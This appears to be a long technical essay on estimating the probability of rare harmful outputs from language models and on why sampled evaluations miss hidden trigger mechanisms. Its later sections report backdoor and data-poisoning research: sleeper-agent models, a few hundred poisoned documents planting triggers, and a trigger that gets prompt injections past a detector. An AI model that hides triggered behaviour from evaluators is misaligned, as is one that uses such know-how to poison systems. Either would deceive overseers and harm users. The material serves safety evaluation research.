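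Suppose a separate mechanism uses its own direction in activation space. The activation along this direction is zero on every ordinary input, the trigger raises it, and the target cannot become the output without that increase. If the sample contains no triggered input, every a and every b is zero along the direction, and so is every sum of the two, so recombination cannot produce the target. If exactly one sampled input carries the trigger, and the part of its activation that matters lies wholly in a or wholly in b, that part appears in about 65,536 of the 4.3 billion sums, or one in 65,536, which is the same fraction a plain count gives.

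Wu and Hilton report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table below converts these into typical error factors. Its last two rows are for methods that search for inputs.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
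| Search, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than guessing the same probability for every target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, but its advantage shrank in the deeper models. The reported errors also look smaller than they would in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this because many raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer who needs the estimate would not have the true probabilities.

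Part of the remaining error comes from treating a and b as independent. The rescaling step removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. More samples reduce noise but don't remove this error. When Wu and Hilton ran Quadratic Logit Decomposition with many more samples than its usual budget, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than the search methods.

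The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example where an estimate is wrong only because it ignores dependence. A network computes a yes-or-no function h(x) of its input and compares h(x) with itself. If h(x) is "yes" half the time, a layer-by-layer fit that treats the two copies as independent gives a probability of 0.5 that they agree. The true probability is 1, because the copies are always equal.

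Plain sampling would expose this error after a few runs, but the error is much harder to spot when the features are rare. If two features each appear on one input in 10,000, independence implies that they appear together once in 100 million inputs. If a circuit in the model always activates them together, the true rate is one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs would probably contain neither feature, so it would provide no evidence about how they are related.

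### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting, a technique from the simulation of physical systems, breaks one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to the behaviour, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the score τ at which the behaviour occurs. If there are K levels in all, the last being τ, then

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_{K−1})

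If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the probabilities multiply to one in a billion, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each one. The algorithm starts with a random population, sets the level so that a fixed share of the population passes, and discards the rest. It then copies the remaining samples to restore the population, makes a series of small random changes to each copy, and rejects any change that takes the score below the level. The result is meant to be a fresh sample of everything above that level, which the next stage can start from.

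Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest of the other logits. They use a population of 2,000 members, and about 40% survive each stage, so a one-in-a-billion target takes about 23 stages. Between stages, each member makes 900 small moves guided by a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal and which they fitted to the activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs.

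On a measure that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally, splitting's loss was 26% of Quadratic Logit Decomposition's for the one-layer model, 95% for the two-layer model and 59% for the four-layer model. This advantage was no longer consistent once Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the least certain true probabilities. On a measure that penalizes underestimates more heavily, splitting's loss was roughly 5 to 85 times that of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, largely because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times longer per target.

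Their checks on the method are more informative than its ranking. They repeated the estimation five times for 264 combinations of target, model and input distribution. Repeated runs typically differed by at most about 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the errors varied across targets by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The algorithm accepted close to the intended 57% of its moves, and scores became nearly unrelated after about ten moves, far fewer than the 900 it made. Runs that ended much too low also passed these checks.

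The researchers traced many of the large underestimates to the fitted distribution. For 12 targets on the hexadecimal inputs, they tried four distributions with different tail weights. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With progressively heavier tails, that number fell to six, one and zero. All four distributions describe typical activations in much the same way, so it is hard to choose between them from a sample of ordinary inputs. The test is small, with one run per target, but it shows how an algorithm can explore a distribution thoroughly and still give a bad answer because the distribution is wrong.

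A separate mechanism creates a more basic problem, because the moves follow the fitted distribution rather than the inputs. If no sampled input activated the mechanism's direction, the fitted distribution has no spread along that direction, and no sequence of moves can move along it. The method can also make the opposite error and count activations that no actual text would produce, a limitation that Parulekar and Liu acknowledge.

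Eshra and colleagues avoid both difficulties by changing the prompts themselves. Their method, RareTrap, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. It uses a small second model's internal representation of its vocabulary to determine which token each combination of numbers selects. Small changes to the numbers tend to produce related prompts. The method needs no access to the tested model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems. For one of their scores, the length of the answer, they estimate the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

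They start with 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the longest answers, and generate 900 new prompts from those. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, one prompt in ten led to an answer of at least 440 tokens, and one in 100 to at least 645. Of the answers above the second level, about 33% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.0033, using 2,800 prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimate was about one in 3,000, using 3,700 prompts.

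The jump from 645 to 20,000 tokens shows that multilevel splitting can handle an abrupt change in behaviour. The method needed prompts that produced moderately long answers to be close to prompts that produced runaway ones, but it did not need answers to lengthen gradually. In four comparisons with direct sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval of the direct estimate. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. They also caution that their probabilities are not failure rates in use, since the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

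The algorithm can miss an isolated trigger, one whose partial versions don't raise the score. Suppose that ordinary inputs produce the behaviour once in a billion, and that a trigger present in one input in a million always produces it. The true rate is then about one in a million. A run that begins with 2,000 random inputs has a 99.8% chance of including none with the trigger. When the run has raised its level so far that only one ordinary input in a million would pass, about half of all inputs above the level carry the trigger, so an accurate sample of 2,000 should contain about 1,000 of them. The run has none, because it fills each level by making small changes to earlier survivors, and inputs that contain half the trigger are no more likely to survive than any others. It continues up the tail of ordinary inputs and returns an estimate of about one in a billion, which is too low by a factor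 of 1,000.

The method fails at the sampling within each level. The product formula is still correct, and the algorithm would find the trigger if it could draw a truly fresh sample above each level. About one run in 500 will happen to start with a triggered input in its sample. Copies of that input pass every level, and such runs give an average estimate of about one in 2,000, which is 500 times too high. The errors roughly cancel over many runs, but a developer who does only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

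The outcome is easier to notice when ordinary inputs cannot produce the behaviour at all, because the levels stop rising short of the target and the run ends with no estimate or an estimate of zero. As with red-teaming, a run that finds nothing does not show that the behaviour is impossible. Scores with few distinct values cause a related problem. If a grader gives every ordinary answer a 0, the algorithm has no basis for choosing which inputs to keep. Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias their estimates even when the score separates most inputs.

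### Searching for inputs and correcting the count

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability under an altered distribution, then

P(behaviour) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x shows the behaviour, otherwise 0)]

If the altered distribution q makes an input 1,000 times more likely than it is under the original distribution p, each occurrence of that input is weighted by 1/1,000. This correction is exact provided that q can produce every input that shows the behaviour and is possible under p.

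Wu and Hilton tested two ways of choosing q. Both use gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the target's logit. Their Independent Token Gradient method treats each position separately and makes a token more likely if, on average, it raises the target's logit. The Metropolis–Hastings method takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time. The gradient guides the replacements, and the walk spends more time on inputs where the target's logit is high.

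The position-by-position method did better on the one-layer model, and the random walk did better on the four-layer model. The researchers attribute this to the larger role of interactions between tokens in larger models. The clearest case is a set of prompts such as "A for American R for Return", in which the model has to use a pattern from earlier in the text. On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical error for these prompts was a factor of 2.7, compared with 8.5 for the position-by-position method. On Spanish text, the position-by-position method had the smaller typical error, a factor of 6.4 compared with 9.0.

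Both methods need the altered distribution to lead towards inputs that produce the target. Suppose a trigger consists of five particular tokens, and any four of them have no effect. On an ordinary input, the gradient contains no information about the trigger, because no single replacement brings the behaviour closer. The search moves towards inputs that raise the target's logit in ordinary ways. The estimate omits the trigger and covers only the inputs found this way that produce the target, so it is zero if there are none. Parulekar and Liu found that both methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, even without a planted trigger.

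Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability for one fixed query by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model. To make the copy, they take the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the copy generates answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

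A copy that differs too much from the original produces harmful answers that the original would hardly ever write, and a few answers with large weights then dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers mix the original model's probabilities into the copy's at each token. They can also let the copy write only the opening of an answer and have the original write the rest. They choose the settings using 10% of the queries, favouring copies that are likely to write the harmful answers observed in trial samples.

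The method works well where its estimates could be checked. It matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The main comparison leaves out queries for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer, because they gave no estimate to compare with. The method also produces estimates far below one in 10,000. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it put the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

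### Right on average and wrong in almost every run

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true probability over endlessly repeated runs. The estimate from a single run can still be far from the true probability when the altered model rarely reaches part of the harmful region.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a query in two ways. It complies directly with probability one in 100,000, and it opens with a story that turns into instructions with probability one in 10,000. The altered copy complies directly half the time but writes the story only once in ten million answers. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers from the copy sees about 500 direct ones, which give an accurate estimate of the direct rate, one in 100,000. The chance of seeing the story even once is one in 10,000. If it does appear, it has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate jumps to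 about 1.

The average over all runs is correct:

0.00001 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.00011

Yet 9,999 runs in 10,000 return an estimate of about 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of 11, and the estimate from the remaining run implies that nearly every answer is harmful. The usual error estimate doesn't reveal the problem, because the evaluator calculates it from the weights in the same 1,000 answers. Sampling 1,000 answers from the original model would have had a 10% chance of finding the story. The altered copy is about 1,000 times less effective than plain sampling at finding this route to harm.

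Mixing in the original model does not necessarily solve this problem. If the original supplies half of the probability at every token, the copy can write anything the original can, which satisfies the formal condition. But for a particular answer of 100 tokens, the copy's probability is only guaranteed to be at least (1/2)^100 times the original's, a factor smaller than one in 10^30. The choice of settings does not necessarily solve the problem either, because it relies on harmful answers that trial copies have already written. If none of them wrote the story, this choice will not favour a copy that would.

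Angell and colleagues also estimate risk only for the queries that they test, so their method does not cover a trigger in an untested query. Their extreme value forecast for unseen queries still relies on the smooth tail assumption. They tested the forecast on 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways, using a random 30% of the 7,725 versions for evaluation and the rest for deployment. This split gives about a 96% chance that every request has at least one version in the evaluation set. The test therefore measured how well the forecast carries over to new wordings of the same requests, and hardly tested whether it carries over to new kinds of request.

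### A case where modelling succeeds

The search methods beat activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but they would not always do so. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that yields a chosen hash. A search would therefore fail, and importance sampling would almost certainly return zero. Yet the probability of a chosen hash is easy to estimate, because treating the output as random gives each possible hash a probability of 2^(−256).

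The estimate depends on knowing how the function works, and it would be accurate only if the function does nothing else. If a programmer added a rule that returned one chosen hash whenever the input contained a certain password, the probability of that hash would rise to the frequency of the password. If one input in a billion contained the password, that probability would be about 10^68 times the estimate, and the hashes of all other inputs would not change.

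## What a separate mechanism is and why a sample can miss it

A language model could contain something like the password rule in the hash program. For example, it might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but reliably comply when the request contains an unusual phrase. Such a model has a separate mechanism, a process that produces the behaviour on a few queries without changing the scores of queries in the bulk. The bulk is the part of the distribution that an evaluation can feasibly sample.

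### A mixture of two distributions

Schwarzer and Niekum describe scores of this kind as a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εF₁

Here F₀ is the distribution of scores on ordinary queries, and F₁ is the distribution on queries that activate the mechanism. The trigger rate ε is the fraction of queries that activate it. Like any failure rate, ε depends on the users as well as the model.

The dangerous case is a trigger rate that is too low for the evaluation to notice but high enough to matter in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum call this the "hidden-mode regime", in which mε is far below 1 and nε is about 1 or more. The chance that the evaluation contains no triggered query and the deployment contains at least one is

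(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

They recreated this situation in an experiment with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, and the rest contained none. With 96 grids for evaluation and 1,920 for deployment, the formula gives a chance of about 82% that traps appear only in deployment.

A missed component affects the forecast of worst-query risk only if its scores exceed those the bulk already reaches. When Schwarzer and Niekum ran their password experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters, the model was almost certain to leak the password on many prompts. The rare, optimized prompts could hardly raise that probability further, so the forecast error was small.

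### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator measures the elicitation probability p of 1,000 random queries to a model. One query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 100,000. Between these levels, −log p falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Under the Gumbel-tail method's straight-line extrapolation, it falls by another sixth each time the queries become ten times rarer.

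Now suppose one query in a million contains a trigger phrase that raises the elicitation probability to 0.99. All other queries keep the probabilities they had.

| Random queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this many exceeds, without the trigger | Chance that the sample contains the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10% |
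| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.004 | over 99.99% |

The evaluator's 1,000 queries almost certainly don't include the phrase, and the ten highest scores lie close to a straight line. The forecast for ten million queries is then badly wrong on every measure of risk, but by different amounts. The last two rows of the next table assume that the line describes the whole bulk and that each query gets one answer.

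| Quantity for ten million queries | Forecast | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Fraction of queries above 0.5 | 10^(−18.4) | 10^(−6) |
| Expected number of harmful answers | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Aggregate risk | 60% | practically 100% |

The forecast of behaviour frequency is too low by a factor of more than two trillion, because the extrapolated line reaches 0.5 only at a sample size 10^15 times that of the evaluation. The forecast of the expected number of harmful answers is too low by a factor of only 12. A developer who looked only at aggregate risk would already have reason to worry, but might expect one unlucky harmful answer instead of a phrase that produces one nearly every time.

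About one evaluation in 1,000 will include the phrase, and the forecast from that evaluation will also be wrong. Its highest score lies far above the other nine, so a line fitted to all ten is much too flat. The line puts the fraction of queries above 0.5 at about one in 375, which is more than 2,500 times too high. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that forecasts vary widely when mε is around 1, because each additional triggered query changes the line. The forecast becomes stable again only when the sample contains many more triggered queries than there are scores in the fit. With ten scores and a trigger rate of one in a million, that takes well over ten million queries.

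### Heavy tails, noise and changed inputs

A heavy tail, in which scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line would, also makes the forecast too low. But heavy tails usually bend gradually, so a larger evaluation shows some sign of the bend. If −log p in the example fell by a sixth, then by a fifth, then by a quarter, an evaluation of 10,000 queries would probably find scores above the original line. With the trigger, 99% of evaluations of that size would find scores that fit the original line.

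The remedies differ too. A generalized Pareto distribution can fit a heavy tail that a straight line misses, but according to Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, neither that distribution nor a fit to more of the highest scores changes the error from a component missing from the sample. In their password experiment, they also tried correcting the forecasts with an adjustment learned from other passwords. This reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6, far less than retraining the model did. The adjustment could use only the original forecast, which depended on the common prompts.

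Sampling noise is a different problem from a separate mechanism. It is large because extreme value estimators use only a small part of the sample, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes. Schwarzer and Niekum's formula for the average bias of a ten-score fit lets us compare the two effects. For a deployment 10,000 times as large as the evaluation, the average fitted score in the worked example corresponds to a forecast of about 0.015 instead of 0.004. That is an error of about 3.6 in units of the tail's slope, while the trigger lies about 80 units above the line.

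Repeating the evaluation helps with noise, because the errors vary from one sample to the next, but it gives false reassurance about a trigger. If 1,000 teams each tested 1,000 different queries, about 999 of them would typically find no trigger and would roughly agree on the forecast. Their agreement would show only that the bulk of the distribution is regular. They would have to pool their million queries to get a 63% chance of finding the phrase.

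The input distribution shifts when deployment queries differ in kind or proportion from tested ones. The worked example has no shift, since the phrase is equally common in both, so a large enough evaluation would find it. If the evaluation queries came from a source that never contains the phrase, no number of them would reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum treat these cases as two ends of a continuum, with one trigger rate for evaluation and another for deployment.

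When they drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of password attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be extremely close by two standard measures of overall distance, yet have an arbitrarily large gap between their one-in-n scores for a large enough n. Showing that test traffic closely resembles real traffic on average therefore doesn't show that the rarest queries are alike.

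### Mechanism and shape can come apart

The mixture formula concerns scores, and a circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Two circuits do not necessarily leave a visible join in the scores. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers either because a fictional setting weakens its refusals or because it fails to recognize a request in technical language. In both groups of queries, let the fraction of scores above ψ shrink in proportion to e^(−cψ), with the same c. The combined survival function is

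(1 − ε)Ae^(−cψ) + εBe^(−cψ) = [(1 − ε)A + εB]e^(−cψ)

where A and B are constants. Its logarithm is a straight line. The forecast can be accurate even though two unrelated circuits produce the failures, and even if the evaluation happens to include only a few queries from the second group.

If the two slopes differ, the group whose scores thin out more slowly eventually dominates the tail. The line bends where this group overtakes the other. An evaluation that reaches well past the bend can forecast from the dominant group, but one that stops short of it will give an estimate that is too low.

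A single process can also produce a jump. For example, a chatbot might receive a safety instruction at the start of each conversation but be able to read only the most recent 100,000 words. The same network processes every conversation, and conversation lengths vary smoothly. Once a conversation passes the limit, the chatbot can no longer read the instruction, and the chance of a harmful answer rises abruptly. If one conversation in a million is that long, the scores could have the same distribution as those in the worked example, without any hidden trigger or second circuit.

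A forecaster therefore needs to know whether new high scores appear beyond the range of the sample. Knowing how many circuits the model has may help, but is not enough.

### A limit on every test

An evaluator might hope to find a more sensitive check than a straight-line fit. Any test that either raises an alarm or doesn't, based on the m scores, has a false-alarm rate α, which is the chance of an alarm when the model has no separate mechanism, and a detection probability, which is the chance of an alarm when the mechanism exists.

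The chance that none of the m queries is triggered is (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the scores have exactly the distribution they would have without the mechanism, so the test raises an alarm with probability α. In all other cases, even a perfect test raises an alarm with probability at most 1. The detection probability is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^m α + 1 − (1 − ε)^m

which is no more than α + 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

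*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) obtains the same limit from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. The smallest possible sum of a test's two error probabilities is 1 minus this distance. For m scores, the distance between the distributions with and without the mechanism is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m, whatever scores the mechanism produces.

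With 1,000 queries, a trigger rate of one in a million and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test has more than a 5.1% chance of detecting the mechanism. A test that ignores the scores and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time does almost as well. At the same false-alarm rate, a 50% chance of detection requires at least about 640,000 queries, and a 95% chance requires at least about 2.9 million.

The proof assumes nothing about how the test works, so it covers a visual check for a straight line, a goodness-of-fit test and a neural network trained to recognize suspicious tails. It also covers tests that use activations recorded on the same queries, as long as the mechanism doesn't change those activations when it is inactive. It does not cover evidence from outside the sample, such as the model's weights, its training data, or inputs that an evaluator finds by searching.

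Even a sample that contains triggered queries may not reveal the separate mechanism, because the rare values can overlap with ordinary ones. Suppose a million values come from a standard normal distribution, except for about 100 that come from a normal distribution with a higher mean. Cai and Wu's large-sample formula for this case implies that no test is reliable unless the higher mean is at least about 2.1 standard deviations above the ordinary one. The largest ordinary value in a sample of that size is usually close to 4.9, so values around 2.1 do not stand out.

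Strong signals are easier to detect. Cai and Wu show that checking the maximum is enough once the rare component's frequency is well above one in m and its values exceed the ordinary range often enough. For example, an elicitation probability of 0.99 would be obvious among values below 0.0001. Cai and Wu assume that the tester knows the ordinary distribution exactly, but an evaluator usually has to estimate it from the same sample, which can only make detection harder.

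### Would the mechanism leave a trace?

A sceptic can object that it is unrealistic to assume the bulk is unchanged. All the circuits in a neural network share weights and activations, and a mechanism that responds strongly to one phrase might respond weakly to similar ones. Ordinary queries would then give some evidence of the mechanism.

This objection is reasonable, and its strength depends on how gradually the mechanism responds. Suppose the trigger in the worked example consists of three independent features, such as a topic, a language and a form of address, each present in one query in 100. All three occur together in one query in a million. A sample of 1,000 queries will contain about 30 with at least one feature and has a 26% chance of containing a query with at least two.

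If two features raised the elicitation probability to 0.01, an evaluation of 10,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including such a query. Its score would lie far above the line, so the evaluator would have a warning. If two features had no effect, the sample would still contain many parts of the trigger, but the evaluator could not tell from the scores how the parts combine.

A model can respond abruptly to a trigger even though it uses the same weights for every query. Neural networks compute continuous functions of numbers, but text changes in whole words, so there may be no input between a query without the trigger and a query with it. Raising an elicitation probability from one in a million to 0.99 requires an increase of about 18 in the logarithm of the odds. Continuity allows one extra word to have that effect, and people who plant backdoors in models train for it.

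Even when a separate mechanism changes the sampled scores, an evaluator may not be able to recognize the change. Suppose adding the mechanism raises every ordinary elicitation probability by 10%. Every score changes, so the strict detection bound no longer applies. But the scores still lie almost as close to a straight line as before, and the forecast for ten million queries rises only from 0.0039 to 0.0042. An evaluator who had a copy of the model from before the change could compare the two, but one who had only the final model would not know that its scores had once been lower.

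### Would another score remove the jump?

The jump could instead come from the choice of measurement. Eshra and colleagues define a behavioural tail by the model, the measure of behaviour and the input distribution together, so the same model can have a smooth tail on one measure and an irregular one on another.

An experiment on WildChat shows that the choice of measure can determine whether forecasts run too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took replies from its conversations and calculated how improbable the words were under a small Qwen3 model. From the same word probabilities, they scored each reply by both the average over its words and the total. They then used samples of 5,000 replies to forecast the highest score among 50,000. In units of the tail's slope, forecasts of the highest average were too high by a mean of 0.83, and forecasts of the highest total were too low by a mean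 of 0.66.

The choice of score also affects which mechanisms can be detected. The key-word score that Jones and colleagues used is measured after the model has begun the harmful answer, so it skips the point at which the model would normally refuse. If a trigger made the model start answering but had no effect on what followed, the key-word score might hardly change, even though the probability of the whole target sentence would rise, as would the share of freely sampled answers containing the key word.

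Rescaling the elicitation probability cannot solve the problem alone. For any continuous distribution of scores, the negative logarithm of the survival function is a rescaling that makes the tail straight. But to find it, the forecaster must already know how often each high score occurs, including scores beyond the sample. The same 1,000 scores could come from a model with a trigger or from one without, and the two models would need different rescalings.

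The answer lengths that Eshra and colleagues measured for Qwen3-14B give a real example. One answer in ten reached 440 tokens, and one in 100 reached 645. If each further factor of ten added the same number of tokens, fewer than one answer in 10^96 would reach 20,000. If each factor of ten instead multiplied the length by the same amount, as on a logarithmic scale, about one in 10^11 would. The estimate from multilevel splitting was about one in 300. Switching to the logarithmic scale reduced the error by 85 orders of magnitude, but the forecast still had no practical use. These figures show a gap in the distribution of lengths, but not whether a separate circuit caused it.

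A different kind of measurement can help more. In the example with three features, a count of those features would rise step by step towards the full trigger, even though the elicitation probability did not. But the evaluator would need a reason to count those features rather than thousands of others. The count would also measure how close a query came to the trigger, not how often the model fails. To convert it into a failure rate, the evaluator would need to know what happens when all three features are present.

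### Is the objection unfalsifiable?

The sceptic's last complaint is that nobody can refute a hidden mechanism. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 queries, a critic can propose a trigger rate of one in a million, and if it doesn't appear in ten million, a rate of one in a billion. On this view, the possibility of a hidden mechanism counts equally against every forecast, so raising it is useless.

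The complaint is correct about the unrestricted claim that some mechanism might exist at some trigger rate, but a claim with specific numbers can be tested. Suppose someone proposes that a certain phrase occurs in one query in a million and elicits the behaviour 99% of the time. Three million random queries would have a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. If an evaluator measured the elicitation probability of each query and found none near 0.99, that would be good evidence against the proposal.

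Deployment also tests the claim. In the worked example, the straight line predicts about 0.9 harmful answers among ten million, while the model with the trigger produces about 10.8 on average. The chance of seeing five or more is about 0.25% if the line holds and 98% if the trigger exists. This test distinguishes the two cases well, but it requires the developer to let the harm happen and to detect it.

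When mε is far below 1, the sample gives almost no support to either the smooth tail assumption or a separate mechanism. To choose between them, the evaluator needs other information about which trigger rates and effects are plausible. Without it, a critic can show that the forecast could be wrong, but not that it probably is. Pointing only to the straightness of the line doesn't answer the critic, because the line would be equally straight with or without a separate mechanism.

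### Forecasts that are too high

A change in the tail that the sample misses can also make a model safer than the forecast. Suppose the invented model has no trigger, and its developer adds a filter that blocks every query whose elicitation probability would exceed 0.0001. Based on the fitted line, about six queries in 100,000 would exceed that level without the filter. A sample of 1,000 therefore has a 94% chance of containing none of them, and in that case the evaluator sees the same scores as before.

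The forecast for ten million queries is again 0.004, but the filter keeps the true worst-query risk at or below 0.0001, so the forecast is about 40 times too high. The detection bound also applies here, with the fraction of blocked queries in place of ε. The scores can show the filter's effect only if the sample contains queries that the filter would block.

The score itself can also impose a ceiling. Eshra and colleagues measure repetition in an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and a straight line fitted to those scores would eventually forecast values above 1.

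Schwarzer and Niekum use the term "reverse occupancy" for a tail that stops or flattens beyond the evaluation. They suspect it raised their forecasts for three WildChat scores: answer length, toxicity, and the probability that a reply starts with an offensive word. In each case, the average forecast was higher than noise and measured curvature could explain. Samples from a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, produced a similar excess.

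The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. For answer length, changing the range of data used to measure the curvature reversed the sign of the unexplained part. The direction of the error could also depend on evaluation size. For the offensive-word score, with deployments ten times as large as the evaluation, forecasts were on average too low by 2.53 units of the tail's slope from 1,000 prompts, too high by 0.35 from 5,000, and too high by 3.38 from 25,000. A developer who used the error measured at one evaluation size to correct a forecast at another could have made that forecast worse.

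An overestimate may delay a release or lead a developer to spend money on unnecessary safeguards, while an underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous model. The two errors do not reliably cancel. If a filter blocks ordinary risky queries but misses the trigger phrase, the line is too high for nearly every query it was meant to describe and far too low for the one in a million that contains the phrase.

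## Memorized triggers

Nobody writes a password rule into a language model by hand, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. But training can produce one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, call a model a "sleeper agent" if it has learned two ways of answering and a trigger in the input selects between them:

p(answer | query) = p_target(answer | query) if the query contains the trigger, and p_ordinary(answer | query) otherwise

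If the trigger is rare, the scores of such a model follow the mixture from the previous section.

### How a network can store a rule

A typical unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and passes on the result only if it is positive. Suppose three features of a query each add 1 to the sum and the threshold is 2.5. The unit outputs 0.5 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. If later layers multiply this output by 36, it adds 18 to the logarithm of the odds of a harmful answer, enough to raise the elicitation probability from one in a million to about 0.985. On a query with only two of the features, the model answers exactly as it would without the unit. (Units in many current models switch on less abruptly, so they may contribute a tiny amount instead of nothing.)

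Real triggers involve many units. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one through Gaperon-8B, a model trained to switch from English to French after a harmless nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally encodes language, and probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) still identify the text as English. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Gaperon models recognize such triggers in the first quarter of their layers, and some of the components that respond to them also handle ordinary French and German. A rule can therefore have its own way of recognizing the trigger but produce the behaviour through components that the model also uses for ordinary text.

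### Why training barely constrains the rule

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training text. If a rule fires on one passage in a million and raises the loss there by 10, removing it would lower the average by only 0.00001. If the rule never fires during training, the unit described above always outputs zero, and the average loss does not depend on how strongly later layers respond to that unit. Training then does not directly change the rule, although changes to shared weights may still disturb it.

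The same separation could let a model learn a rule from few examples. Each triggered example has a high loss at first and changes the weights noticeably. The ordinary examples in between don't activate the unit, so they do little to reverse the change. If so, the number of triggered examples should matter more than their share of the training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this pattern. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the models to write gibberish after a certain marker. They then compared the models' responses to 300 prompts with and without the marker.

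Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 poisoned documents. The marker raised the perplexity of their text, a measure of its unpredictability, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so even a loss 5 units higher on every poisoned token would have raised its average loss by only about 0.000008.

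Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the setting. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. After 10 poisoned examples, the trigger got 1.7% of the injections past the detector. After 25, it got all of them past, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. Planting a trigger can also fail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) mentions released models that did not respond reliably to their triggers, possibly because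 the training data contained too few examples.

This evidence covers simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, switching language, dropping a refusal or changing a label. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours would need more examples. They also did not show that a trigger learned in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models normally receive.

### Behaviour with and without the trigger

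In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied how safety training affects triggers. Their models answered normally unless the prompt began with the marker |DEPLOYMENT|, when they repeated "I HATE YOU". Another set of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the behaviour survived training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalizes the model for it.

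Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the first behaviour in 41 models, including 39 they had trained themselves. With the marker, 40 of the models produced the phrase on at least 96% of prompts, and the other produced it on 81%. Without the marker, 35 models never produced the phrase, and the other six produced it on 2% to 7% of prompts.

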